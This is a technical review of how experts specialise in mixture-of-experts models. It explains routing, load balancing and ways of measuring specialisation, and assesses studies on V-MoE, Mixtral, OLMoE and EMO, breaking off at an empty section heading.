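# How experts specialise in vision, multimodal and language mixture-of-experts models

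## Experts, routers and how specialisation is measured

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that keeps many parallel sub-networks, or experts, in some of its layers and runs only a few of them on each piece of input. The idea dates from 1991. It is appealing because a model can hold many more parameters than it uses for each piece of input, so its capacity can grow without a matching rise in computation. Open models that handle both images and text now commonly use this design.

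Experts usually develop their specialities during training, rather than having subjects assigned by designers. A small learned layer, the router, sends each input to some of the experts. Earlier studies reviewed in *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (Marsili, Kang and colleagues, 2026) report that experts in language models divide mostly by type of word and part of speech, and less by subject. Results from V-MoE, an image classifier presented in *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2021), suggested a division by subject matter. Results from LIMoE, a 2022 image-and-text model, suggested separate experts for images and for text. Some experts may also come to serve every modality, or kind of input. All of these claims rest on counts of which inputs go to which experts, and such counts are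 easy to misread.

### Inside the layer

Most of these models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the input, while feed-forward layers transform each position separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces a feed-forward layer, and each expert is a small feed-forward network.

The input is split into tokens, which are word pieces in text and small square patches in images. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 14 by 14, gives 256 patches. The network represents each token as a vector x, a list of numbers, and in the standard design the layer applies the same procedure to text and image tokens.

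The router holds one vector of weights per expert. Multiplying x by each of these gives a score s for each expert, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_i(x) = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The router keeps the k largest of these numbers and sets the others to zero. If g_i(x) stands for the result and e_i(x) for the output of expert i, the layer returns

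MoE(x) = Σ_i g_i(x) e_i(x)

and only the experts with a non-zero g_i have to run. Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and the softmax gives 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The layer runs the first two experts and returns 0.5 e_1(x) + 0.3 e_2(x). Many recent models also divide the surviving weights by their sum, which here makes them 0.625 and 0.375. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts*, give the reason: when the softmax is flat, most of the probability falls on experts that do not run, and without rescaling the output would be too small.

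The number of experts and the value of k vary widely between models. V-MoE has 32 experts in a layer and normally uses k = 2. It also adds a little random noise to the routing scores, which changes about 15% of routing decisions in the early layers and 2 to 3% in the deeper ones. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a recent open image-and-text model, has 48 mixture-of-experts layers with 128 experts each and uses k = 8. Each token therefore passes through 384 of the model's 6,144 experts. Every layer has its own experts and routes tokens afresh, so expert 17 in layer 3 has no particular connection to expert 17 in layer 40.

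### Capacity and load balancing

Hardware works best when all experts have the same amount to do, so designers often fix in advance how many tokens an expert may take from one batch. Riquelme and colleagues set this capacity at

B = round(k N P C / E)

for N images of P patches each, E experts, and a factor C that allows some slack. With k = 2, 32 experts and 1,600 patches in the batch, an even split would give each expert 100 assignments. V-MoE's usual training value of C = 1.05 raises the limit to 105.

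*Routers in Vision Mixture of Experts* (Liu, Blondel and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way of filling these places. The layer goes through the tokens in order and gives each one its top-scoring expert if that expert still has room, then makes another pass for the second choices. A token whose expert is full loses that assignment. If it loses all k assignments, it is called a dropped token. No expert processes it at that layer, and its vector continues along the residual connection, which carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the output. The router's choices can therefore differ from the experts' actual workload, and a study has to make clear which of the two it counted.

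In an alternative scheme called "expert choice", each expert takes a fixed number of the tokens that score highest for it, so some tokens get many experts and some get none. Soft mixtures give each expert weighted blends of tokens instead of single ones. Liu and colleagues found that expert choice generally beat the usual scheme on image recognition, and that soft mixtures generally beat both for the same computing budget. However, soft mixtures don't assign patches to particular experts, so most measures of specialisation would need rethinking.

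Capacity limits alone do not stop a router from sending most tokens to a few experts. Those experts receive most of the training signal, improve, and attract still more tokens, until a layer with 128 experts effectively has a handful. A load-balancing loss is a penalty during training that works against this. The version from the Switch Transformer, a language model, is

α E Σ_i f_i P_i

where f_i is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, P_i is the average softmax probability of that expert, and α sets the strength. When everything is even the sum comes to α, and it rises as tokens and probability pile up on the same experts.

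V-MoE uses two penalties together. One evens out the total softmax weight of the experts, and the other evens out an estimate of how many tokens each expert receives. The first penalty alone is not enough, as Riquelme and colleagues show with an example that has three experts and k = 1. Half of the tokens have weights 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the other half have weights 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Every expert averages 0.5, which satisfies the first penalty, but the middle expert is never selected. Other models, such as Kimi-VL, another open image-and-text model, use no penalty and instead add a learned offset to each expert's score.

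Balancing sends some tokens to experts that are not their best match, which helps create the patterns that researchers later read as specialisation. In *Lit Up but Not Needed*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) set Kimi-VL's balancing offsets to zero in the trained model. The number of experts that handled almost only images fell from 144 to 53, while accuracy on each test changed by at most 5 points, which was within the noise.

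### Shared by design, or shared through training

An expert can process both images and text either because the router learned to send it both or because the architecture sends it every token. Shared experts are the second kind, since they process every token without routing. In the language model DeepSeekMoE, they are meant to learn what is broadly useful so that the routed experts can specialise. Kimi-VL has two shared experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B has an ordinary feed-forward network that runs alongside its 128 routed experts and plays the same role. Because the design of these models makes these components process both modalities, their use by both is not evidence about what training produces.

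A modality-general expert, by contrast, is a routed expert that comes through training to receive images and text at similar rates, although the router could have kept them apart. If an always-on expert already does the work that images and text have in common, routed experts may be less likely to learn it. This is more a plausible guess than an established result, but it is a reason for caution when comparing models with and without always-on experts.

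Designers can also build separation into a model. *MoST* (2026), a model for speech and text, divides its routed experts into non-overlapping text and audio groups, so finding audio experts in such a model would only confirm the design.

### Counting what each expert receives

Most studies use a record of which experts each token went to. Marsili and colleagues distinguish two ways to total it. Activation adds one for each expert in a token's top k, while routing mass adds the expert's weight g_i. If the router gives one expert a weight of 0.6 and another 0.05 for the same token, each counts as one activation, but the first contributes far more to the output.

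Riquelme and colleagues measured specialisation in V-MoE by the average routing weight per class. They passed images from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, through the model. For every pair of expert and class, they averaged the weight that the expert received over all patches of all images in that class. This gives a table for each layer, with 1,000 rows for the classes and 32 columns for the experts. An expert that specialises in dogs has high values in the dog rows of its column. However, the label applies to the whole image while routing happens patch by patch, so a patch showing grass behind a dog is counted under the dog's class.

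For models that take both images and text, the basic measure of specialisation is an expert's text share, the fraction of its tokens that are text. This measure needs careful interpretation because images usually supply many more tokens than text does. If a batch contains 900 image patches and 100 text tokens, an expert that receives 90 of the patches and 30 of the text tokens has a text share of only 25%, even though it receives 30% of the text tokens and 10% of the patches.

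| | Image patches | Text tokens | Text share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the batch | 900 | 100 | |
| Received by the expert | 90 | 30 | 30 / 120 = 25% |
| Rate | 10% | 30% | 30 / (10 + 30) = 75% |

By raw count this looks like an image expert. But a text token is three times as likely as a patch to go there, and if the batch had held equal numbers of both, three quarters of the expert's input would have been text. Text share in this second sense is

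P(e | text) / (P(e | image) + P(e | text))

where P(e | text) is the rate at which text tokens go to expert e. In the data of Ge and colleagues, image tokens outnumbered text tokens 18 to 1. An expert with no preference at all would then have a raw text share of one in nineteen, or about 5%, so it is no surprise that the raw measure put 60% of Qwen3-VL's experts below 5%. Marsili and colleagues avoided the problem at the sampling stage by taking 3,840 patches and the same number of text tokens.

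Even the corrected measure depends on the sample. For the same Qwen3-VL model, Marsili and colleagues counted 462 experts with a text share of at most 5%, while Ge and colleagues counted 983. Part of the gap may arise because Marsili and colleagues took their text from text-only question sets, whereas Ge and colleagues' multimodal set pairs questions with images. Ge and colleagues also found that the experts they class as vision-exclusive received 0.6% of the routing assignments for text inside image prompts, compared with 1 to 4% for ordinary text.

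Text share also doesn't measure how many tokens an expert receives. Ge and colleagues count an expert as vision-exclusive if it takes image tokens at more than ten times the rate of text tokens, which corresponds to a text share below about 9%, and also receives more than an even share of the image tokens. Only 727 experts in Qwen3-VL meet both conditions, so at least 256 of the 983 are heavily skewed towards images but receive no more than an even share of the image tokens.

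*Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) addresses the further difficulty that images and text normally differ in content as well as format. The researchers rendered written instructions as images and compared how often each expert was active for the two versions. They counted an expert as visual if the difference in frequency exceeded 0.2. They also tried 0.3 but found too few experts, which shows how much the number of "visual experts" depends on the threshold.

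### Entropy, overlap and chance

Entropy describes how evenly an expert's input is mixed. For two modalities and a text share s, it is

H = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

Entropy is 0 bits for an expert that takes only one modality and 1 bit for an even mix. The expert in the example, with a text share of 75%, has an entropy of 0.81 bits. An expert with a text share of 25% would have the same entropy, so the text share is also needed to tell which modality the expert mostly takes.

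The same word often refers to something else, namely how widely the tokens of one modality spread over the experts of a layer. ElKady and colleagues report this second kind for Qwen3-Omni, a model that takes audio, video and text. It peaks at 3.97 in layer 5 and falls to 3.12 by layer 47, in units where 128 equally used experts would give 4.85. The peak corresponds to about 53 equally used experts and the low point to about 23. Neither figure shows whether any single expert is mixed, since a layer could spread its images over 50 experts and its text over 50 others. (The extra entropy losses in LIMoE's training likewise concern how routing spreads over the experts, and not the mix of modalities inside one expert.)

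Other measures compare sets of experts, such as those that handle photographs of trains and those that handle photographs of freight cars. The Jaccard overlap is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance, which depends on the size of the sets. Two random sets of 8 experts out of 128 share 8 × 8 / 128 = 0.5 experts on average, and more than half the time they share none, so sharing three is already well above chance. Two random sets of 120 out of 128 have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.88. ElKady and colleagues report average overlaps between topics of 0.97 in the first 28 layers of Qwen3-Omni and 0.88 over all 48, but these figures mean little without the set sizes. They also compared the 20 most active experts per modality in the first 28 layers with those in the last 20 layers and found 18 in common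 for audio. This comparison appears to match experts by number across layers. If so, it cannot show that audio stays with the same experts.

Marsili and colleagues include the baseline in their score for how much two object classes share experts. An expert belongs to a class's set if it handles at least a minimum number of patches in 60% or more of that class's images. They take the overlap between two classes' sets, subtract the average overlap of those two classes with all other classes, and divide the result by the standard deviation over all pairs. A score of 3 means the overlap is three standard deviations above that average.

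They also use nearest-neighbour purity, which is calculated from the token vectors and not from the routing. For each token, they find the most similar vectors and calculate the share that have the same label. With 12 equally common labels, chance gives about 8%. High purity shows that the vectors contain label information a router could use, but not whether the router uses it.

### Why a match with a label is not enough

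An expert that receives mostly patches from medical images may do something specific to medicine, or it may respond to a texture or colour that is common in microscope slides. Routing records alone are not enough to tell which. Ge and colleagues tested a similar question with ASCII art, which is pictures made of typed characters. When given to the models as text, ASCII art went to the vision-exclusive experts far more often than ordinary captions of the same things did. The routing stayed the same when the researchers shuffled the characters in each line, which destroyed the picture, so the experts were responding to runs of non-linguistic characters rather than to shapes.

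The routing record describes what goes into an expert, but specialisation in the interesting sense concerns what the expert does with its input. Riquelme and colleagues point out that experts could learn very similar functions, with the router mainly spreading the load. Conversely, a single expert could treat the patches and words it receives quite differently, because it is a non-linear network. An even text share therefore doesn't show whether experts have learned different functions, or whether each expert processes patches and words in the same way.

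Interventions test more directly whether the choice of expert matters. Riquelme and colleagues replaced V-MoE's trained routers with random ones, one layer at a time. Performance held up well at most intermediate layers and fell most at the last two, so the choice of expert matters there. Ablation removes the experts themselves. Ge and colleagues do this either by re-routing, which sends each token to its next-best expert, or by zeroing, which keeps the routing but drops the removed expert's output. They can also limit the removal to image or text positions, which helps show where a model relies on an expert that both modalities use. Every ablation needs a control, since removing hundreds of experts may harm performance whichever ones they are. In their test on Qwen3-VL, re-routing around all 727 vision-exclusive experts lowered average accuracy on five image benchmarks by 0.8 points, compared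 with 2.4 points when random sets of the same size were removed.

So routing preferences can be strong even when the model has very little need for the expert. Ge and colleagues found that the removed experts had not been inactive, since their outputs were of ordinary size and their inputs included the informative parts of the image. Other experts could evidently make up for their loss. Ablation measures how much a model depends on an expert after the rest of the network has had the chance to compensate, so an expert can contribute to the output and still score close to zero.

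## The view that language experts divide by word and grammar

Researchers who looked at which tokens went to which experts in language models mostly found groups of similar words. One expert received punctuation and another received verbs, while experts for subjects such as biology or philosophy were hard to find. Later work supports this view, showing that a token's part of speech can be predicted correctly 75 to 89% of the time from the list of experts it visited. However, some experts do receive more text from particular subjects, and a change to pretraining has produced a model whose experts divide by subject. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers group the tokens before counting them.

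### Early findings, 2022 to 2024

*ST-MoE* (2022) describes a text model with an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. It gives examples of encoder experts that specialise in punctuation, conjunctions and articles, verbs, proper names, counting and numbers, and visual descriptions. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) repeats these examples. Nearly all of them are classes of word, and even the expert for visual descriptions may be responding to single words for colour or position. The researchers chose the examples because they were notable, so we can't tell from them how common such experts are.

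In the decoder, however, *ST-MoE* reports no meaningful specialisation by either meaning or grammar. For example, the encoder sent sentinel tokens (placeholders that mark gaps in the training text for the decoder to fill) to a few experts, while the decoder spread them almost evenly. One suggested reason is that the decoder routes fewer tokens together (groups of 456, against 2,048 in the encoder) and a larger share of them are sentinels, so each group covers a narrower range of meanings. Later studies did find specialisation in decoder-only models, which include most current language models.

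*Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reports the best-known test of whether experts specialise by subject. Mixtral has 32 layers, each with 8 experts, and sends each token to two experts per layer (k = 2). Its developers ran it on parts of the Pile, a large collection of text from separate sources, and compared how often each expert was selected in the first layer, a middle layer and the last. Scientific papers from ArXiv, biology abstracts from PubMed and philosophy papers produced very similar distributions in all three layers. Only a set of mathematics problems differed, and only marginally. Expert selection was more clearly related to grammar and format. In code, for example, the tokens that indent a line always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers.

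Mixtral is an old model with few experts, but *RouterInterp* (2026) repeated the test on a newer model and found much the same result. It divides the share of an expert's tokens that come from one source by that source's share of the whole collection, so a value of 1 means no preference. A few experts strongly preferred a single source, but across whole layers the values stayed close to 1, and for most pairs of expert and source they were at or below it. *RouterInterp* cautions that an expert could still specialise in something much narrower than a Pile source, such as dates or citations. If every source contained about the same amount of it, the expert would appear to have no preference.

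*OpenMoE* (2024) makes the strongest claim for the importance of the word itself, which it calls "context-independent specialization". Every entry in a model's vocabulary has a number, or token ID, and tokens with the same ID often go to the same expert whatever the surrounding text. If so, an expert that seems to specialise in verbs may be responding to particular word pieces, many of which happen to be verbs, rather than to grammar.

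### Part of speech in six models

These early observations came mostly from papers that introduced a new model and looked at routing in passing. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024) compared six open models with one method in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*. They took 5,000 random English sentences from OntoNotes, a collection in which every word has a part-of-speech label, and recorded the experts that each token visited. The sentences came to 116,379 tokens with Mixtral's vocabulary. When a word is split into several tokens, each token takes the word's label, so both halves of "humanities" count as nouns.

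Their first measure is the combined share of tokens from one part of speech that go to the k experts handling the most of them in a given layer. Suppose 1,000 verbs each go to two of Mixtral's eight experts. An even spread would give each expert 250 of the 2,000 assignments, so the top two would have 25%. Mixtral's average over layers and parts of speech was 50%.

| Model | Experts per layer | k | Share of the top k experts | Even spread | Accuracy of guessing part of speech |
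|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 16 | 4 | 51.9% | 25.0% | 86% |
| Mixtral | 8 | 2 | 50.2% | 25.0% | 84% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 16 | 2 | 48.5% | 12.5% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 64 | 6 | 43.6% | 9.4% | 80% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 4 | 38.9% | 6.7% | 82% |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 48.8% | 12.5% | 75% |

Individual layers can far exceed these averages. In Phi-3.5-MoE's most specialised layers, the top two experts handled 85% of punctuation, 62% of verbs and 61% of nouns.

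A layer that sent half of all its tokens to the same two experts would score 50% on this measure for every part of speech, without any specialisation. Antoine and colleagues therefore also compared the mix of parts of speech in each expert with the mix in the whole text, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match. The divergence averaged 0.21 for DBRX, 0.23 for Mixtral, and between 0.53 and 0.73 for the other four models. So the experts do receive different mixes of parts of speech, but in DBRX and Mixtral the differences are much smaller than one might conclude from the 50% figures.

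The last column of the table comes from a second experiment. For each token, Antoine and colleagues listed the experts that processed it, from the first layer to the last. In Mixtral, this list has 64 numbers, two for each of 32 layers. They trained a small neural network to predict which of 15 parts of speech a token was from this list alone. They used two thirds of the tokens for training and the rest for testing. Keeping only the highest-scoring expert in each layer lowered accuracy by at most three points.

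These accuracies are high for a classifier that never sees the word, which shows that routing carries plenty of information about the word. But they don't show that it carries grammatical information beyond the word's identity. Guessing the most common part of speech for each word form is right 91% of the time, so a router that responded only to token identity could produce every accuracy in the table. Common words also appear in both the training and the test tokens, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise particular words by their paths. A cleaner test of grammar would take words such as "drink", which can be a noun or a verb, and check whether the two uses go to different experts.

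Antoine and colleagues found this result for short English sentences that the models read, and did not examine text that the models generated. Marsili and colleagues found one similarity in multimodal models, where the vectors of text tokens group better by part of speech than by dataset.

### Why routing would follow the word

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of word pieces, and each piece has an embedding, a vector that the model looks up whenever the piece occurs. The embedding of "the" is the same in a poem and in a patent. Residual connections carry the embedding forward, so it remains part of the token's vector in every later layer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, use this to take a routing score apart. If g is the router's weight vector for an expert and x₀ is the token's embedding, then

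score = g · x₀ + g · (attention outputs so far) + g · (expert-layer outputs so far)

The split is an approximation because each vector in the formula is first divided by the same normalising factor. Apart from that factor, the first term depends only on the word piece, so context can enter only through the other two terms.

A layer might have three experts and k = 1. If the embedding adds 2, 0 and 0 to their scores and the context adds 0.5, 1 and 0, the totals are 2.5, 1 and 0, so the layer uses the first expert. It will keep using that expert for this word piece unless the context adds over 2 more to another expert's score than to the first's. A component that added 5 to all three scores would not affect which expert is chosen, so Li and colleagues measure a component's influence by the variance of what it adds across the experts.

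They applied the method to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral, using the first 32 tokens of texts from a web collection. When they plotted the scores from embeddings alone, most tokens clustered by part of speech. Function words (such as "the" and "of") formed separate clusters, while content words overlapped, possibly because many of them belong to more than one part of speech. An embedding contains no information about the surrounding sentence, so these clusters must reflect the part of speech a word usually has. This fits the idea that grammatical specialisation is largely a by-product of vocabulary.

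However, the embedding's direct effect on routing in OLMoE was strong only in the first two expert layers and then fell rapidly. From about the fifth layer onwards, the outputs of earlier expert layers usually influenced routing most. Attention, which brings in the surrounding words, had its strongest effect in the first layer, so context affects routing from the start.

Token identity could still reach the deeper layers indirectly. If the word piece decides which expert runs in the second layer, that expert's output may affect routing much later. Li and colleagues tested for such long-range influence in OLMoE by removing the contribution of one second-layer expert at a time and measuring how far the selected experts moved in the ranking at three later layers. Removing expert 9 strongly reordered the ranking in all three, including the last layer, while removing any of the others had little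 effect. But Li and colleagues did not test whether expert 9 passes on information about the word. A few experts produce outputs of extreme size, which can change later routing for reasons unrelated to language.

The vocabulary explanation also fits the order in which models learn. *OpenMoE* reports that models learn their routing early in training. At that stage the router already has access to the identity of each word piece, but information about subject has to come from layers that have learned very little. The last layers of the network prepare to predict the next word piece, so routing there may follow the output vocabulary. *Mixtral of Experts* gives this reason for the fixed routing of indentation in the first and last layers.

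### Evidence for experts with subjects

OLMoE has become a common test case because its developers released the training data and code along with the model. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) examine specialisation by domain and by vocabulary separately, and report that routing is highly specialised. Both camps can cite this work, since it treats domain specialisation as worth measuring, and Antoine and colleagues cite it for the finding that a token ID often goes to the same expert regardless of context.

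Liang (2026), in *Not All Models Suit Expert Offloading*, studied whether neighbouring tokens use the same experts, which matters when a computer can hold only some of the experts in fast memory. Experts that specialise by domain contributed more to this consistency than experts that specialise by vocabulary. This makes sense because a text's subject stays the same from word to word, while the part of speech keeps changing.

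Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, looked for experts with subjects in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE. Their three domains are really three test sets: emotion labels for dialogue from television scripts, the MMLU exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each expert and domain they calculate

S = (1 − H) A

where A is the fraction of the domain's inputs that activate the expert, and H is an entropy term that is low when the router is certain. A domain expert should score high on one test set and low on the others. Separately, they look for "driver experts" by disturbing the routing scores slightly and measuring how much the model's predictions change.

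Only a minority of experts showed a strong domain preference, and general experts accounted for most activations in all three domains. To test whether the domain experts affected accuracy, Hu and colleagues multiplied their routing scores by a factor such as 1.2. On the mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 80.1 to 82.1% in Mixtral, from 84.6 to 86.8% in DeepSeek-MoE and from 81.2 to 81.6% in Qwen1.5-MoE. On MMLU, the gains were about one point. Lowering the scores reduced accuracy in every case.

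The published tables include no run with randomly chosen experts, so we can't be confident that the gains come from domain knowledge. For mathematics, strengthening domain experts and strengthening driver experts give accuracies that are identical to four decimal places in all three models, which looks like a copying error. The test sets also differ in both format and subject, and MMLU alone covers 57 subjects, so an expert that is more active on MMLU may be responding to the style of exam questions.

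The words that activate these experts could also reflect a division by vocabulary. Hu and colleagues list "revolution", "hypertension" and "treaty" for the domain experts on MMLU, and "percent", "multiple" and "average" for those on mathematics. The driver experts on MMLU respond to words such as "what", "how" and "because". An expert that receives "hypertension" and "percent" might specialise in a subject or in a set of technical word pieces.

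Specialisation by subject may also appear in the individual neurons inside each expert. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) identifies neurons that matter for exactly one domain. In every layer tested, each domain's neurons took up a larger share in some experts than they did overall. Such an expert can still contain neurons for several domains, in which case counting the tokens it receives would make it look general.

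### A model trained to have subject experts

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) shows that changing the training procedure can produce experts for subjects, so vocabulary and grammar are not the only things a router can learn from text. The method needs no subject labels, because it relies on the fact that the words of one document usually share a subject. During training, it averages the router's probabilities over all tokens of a document, and the d experts with the highest averages become that document's pool. The router then chooses each token's experts from this pool. With 128 experts, for instance, it might choose 8 for each token of a medical article from the same pool of 32. The value of d varies at random from document to document so that the model doesn't come to depend on one pool size.

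Load balancing can hinder specialisation by subject. Many training set-ups calculate the balancing penalty over a small batch of only a few documents. If those documents are all about medicine, the penalty still pushes their tokens to spread over all the experts, which discourages any one expert from specialising in medicine. Wang and colleagues instead balanced the load over a much larger and more varied set of documents. The standard model they trained for comparison, apparently with the same broad balancing, still developed experts for word classes, so small-batch balancing can't be the whole reason why experts in ordinary models specialise by word.

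That comparison model had the same architecture as EMO, with 127 routed experts and one always-on shared expert per layer, and was trained on the same one trillion tokens. Wang and colleagues took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents and sorted them into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities. In the standard model, the clusters corresponded to prepositions, proper names, definite articles and forms of "to be", and each document's tokens were scattered across many clusters. In EMO, the clusters corresponded to subjects such as health, news reporting and US politics, and most of a document's tokens fell into the same cluster. An AI system wrote the cluster descriptions, so the exact names may be imprecise, but the difference in how documents scatter doesn't depend on them.

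Wang and colleagues ran a harder test, which was whether a model can handle a subject using only that subject's experts. For each subject in MMLU and its more difficult version, MMLU-Pro, they kept the experts that the router favoured most and deleted the rest.

| Experts kept | Drop in accuracy, EMO | Drop in accuracy, standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

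When only a few experts were kept, the standard model still performed poorly, even with a more elaborate method of choosing them. Answering biology questions appears to require most of the experts in such a model, as one would expect if it sends prepositions to some experts and nouns to others whatever the subject.

With all experts present, EMO scores between 0.8 and 1.9 points lower than the standard model on four of the five groups of tests, and 0.4 points higher on MMLU. Wang and colleagues describe this as matching the standard model. Experts can therefore specialise by subject with little loss in test scores, at least in a model of this size, but the usual training did not produce such experts.

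### Whether the two sides measure the same thing

Both sides count which tokens reach which experts. One groups the tokens by word or part of speech, and the other groups them by the document or test set they come from. These groupings are connected, because different subjects use different words. If a router responded to nothing except the word piece w, the rate at which a domain's tokens reach expert e would be

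P(e | domain) = Σ_w P(w | domain) P(e | w)

and the domains would still differ. Imagine that such a router sends every medical term, and nothing else, to one expert. If medical terms make up 10% of the tokens in medical articles and 1% elsewhere, that expert receives medical text at ten times the rate of other text. It would pass as a domain expert even though the router has no information about the subject beyond the single word.

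Comparisons between subjects can also hide real differences in routing. Articles, prepositions, punctuation and other common tokens make up a large part of any English text. If they were 60% of the tokens and always went to the same experts, two subjects would share at least 60% of their routing even if every other token went to different experts. The similar distributions in Mixtral are therefore compatible with modest specialisation among content words.

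To separate the two explanations, a study has to keep the word the same and change the subject, for example by checking whether "of" goes to different experts in medical and legal articles. Neither Antoine and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues did this. The clusters in *EMO* come closest to such a test. In the standard model, prepositions clustered with other prepositions, while in EMO the words of a document, including common ones, mostly clustered together. For ordinary pretraining, this favours the word-based view, at least for most tokens. The domain experts that Hu and colleagues found are a small minority, and much of these experts' apparent preference for a domain could come from its technical vocabulary.

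The deletion test instead measures whether the experts preferred for a subject are sufficient to handle it. An expert can be used preferentially for medical text without containing enough to answer medical questions, and the standard model's losses show that its preferred experts were far from sufficient.

### Layers, number of experts and training

The balance between specialising by word and by subject shifts with depth. When Antoine and colleagues retrained their classifier without some of the layers, leaving out the first layers hurt part-of-speech prediction more than leaving out the last ones for DBRX, DeepSeek-MoE and Phi-3.5-MoE. This agrees with the rapid decline in the embedding's influence that Li and colleagues found. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes a loose order in which early experts join word fragments together, middle ones handle syntax, deeper ones retrieve domain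 knowledge, and late ones enforce formatting. Its case studies include an expert in OLMoE for patent and legal citations, and middle-layer experts that raise the probability of likely continuations after words such as "and" or "but".

Wang and colleagues found the same direction of change with a different measure. They averaged the routing of web documents within each of 24 subject categories and compared the categories by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two routing profiles are proportional. In the standard model most pairs of categories scored above 0.6, while in EMO the similarity fell below 0.4, especially in later layers. Both models had little subject structure in their early layers and more in their later ones. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that routing by language also varies with depth, with language-specific routing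 in early and late layers and more overlap between languages in the middle.

The effect of the number of experts is less clear. With only eight experts in a layer, each one has to handle a broad mix of tokens, and Mixtral's experts differ little in part of speech. But the number of experts can't explain why the average divergence is almost three times as high for Phi-3.5-MoE (0.60) as for DBRX (0.21), since both have 16 experts per layer. Hu and colleagues conclude that Mixtral specialises more strongly by domain than the two models with 60 or more experts, but this comparison is hard to rely on. They base it on unusually low values of S, although by their own definition a high value marks a domain expert. The standard model in *EMO* had 128 experts per layer and still sorted tokens into word classes. More experts allow narrower specialities, but evidently don't make the experts specialise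 by subject.

Training history is a further complication. Some developers train a mixture-of-experts model from scratch, while others use sparse upcycling, which converts an ordinary network by copying its feed-forward layers to make the experts. These copies start out identical and must become different through further training. Nguyen, Doan and colleagues (2024), in *LibMoE*, report that the two methods lead to different routing patterns, so differences between finished models may partly reflect how they began. Wang and colleagues tried a related conversion, applying their document pools to a standard model only in the last phase of its training. The experts began to organise by subject, but less well than in the model that had used pools from the start.

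## The view that vision experts divide by subject matter

An image patch has no fixed identity as a word piece does, so a vision model's router has to rely on other properties, such as the patch's colour, its position or the object it shows. In V-MoE, where this view began, the last few layers sent different classes of image to different experts, while the early layers sorted patches by position. Later image classifiers show a similar change with depth. However, these models all learned from class labels, and the pattern is weaker or absent in models with other training goals. Experts trained to redraw sketches grouped them by shape, and experts in one image generator responded to position and the stage of generation but hardly to class.

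### The V-MoE experiments

Riquelme and colleagues built V-MoE from the Vision Transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches. They put expert layers either in every second block or only in the last few. Each expert layer has 32 experts and sends each patch to two of them. They pretrained the model on JFT-300M, a collection of about 305 million images in 18,291 classes. The labels were produced partly automatically and contain errors. For most of the analysis, they then fine-tuned the model on ImageNet.

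The best-known result comes from heat maps of the average routing weights per class, which the researchers drew for each of the 16 expert layers in V-MoE-H/14, a large version of the model. In the last few layers, each expert had high weights for a small set of classes and low weights for the others. The early layers showed no such pattern. The researchers saw similar patterns before fine-tuning on ImageNet, so its labels did not create them.

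They then made the same kind of plot for patch position instead of class, with 730 tokens per image. In the first few expert layers, the routers tended to distribute patches by position. This may be because patches in the same place often look alike, since corners tend to show background and the centre tends to show the object. The model also adds position information to every patch at the start, so a router could respond to that directly. Riquelme and colleagues suggest that early experts may also handle basic shapes and colours, but they plotted only class and position.

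The routing weights also change with depth. In the lower layers, a patch's two chosen experts had similar weights, and both were usually low. With 32 experts, the top weight can't fall below 1/32, and a value near that means the router weights all the experts almost equally. Towards the end of the network, the top weight approached 1 and the second approached 0, so the model mostly relied on one expert per patch even though it still ran two.

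In every layer, including the last ones, patches from most images went to most of the 32 experts. This seems to conflict with a division by class, but the count includes any expert that received at least one patch. An image with 730 tokens and two experts per token produces 1,460 assignments, or about 46 per expert if they were spread evenly. Most patches from a photograph of a dog could go to two or three experts, while patches of grass, sky and furniture went to nearly all the others.

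Riquelme and colleagues ran their random-router test on another version, V-MoE-L/16. Replacing a single router did the most harm in the last two expert layers, 21 and 23, and layer 21 was the more sensitive of the two. Among the intermediate layers, layer 9 also stood out as sensitive. They also shuffled the trained weights among the experts, which keeps the sizes of the weights realistic. This made the results worse, so unusual weight sizes can't explain the damage.

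In a second test, they randomised all the routers from the first expert layer up to a chosen depth. Performance fell quickly as they included more layers. The early routers therefore matter in combination, even though the network can make up for losing almost any one of them.

The importance of the last layers suggested a design that uses less compute, with experts only near the end of the network. The table compares the two designs with an ordinary Vision Transformer of the same type. In the few-shot test, the model receives five labelled examples of each ImageNet class.

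| Model | Parameters | Precision on JFT | ImageNet, five examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 0.66 billion | 56.68% | 76.95% |
| Experts in five late blocks | 2.7 billion | 60.12% | 78.08% |
| Experts in every second block | 7.2 billion | 60.62% | 78.21% |

Experts in five late blocks gave 87% of the improvement on JFT. The models with experts also used 11% and 36% more computation in training, so some of the improvement may not come from specialisation. Even so, experts help most in the layers with the clearest class patterns.

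### What the class plots leave open

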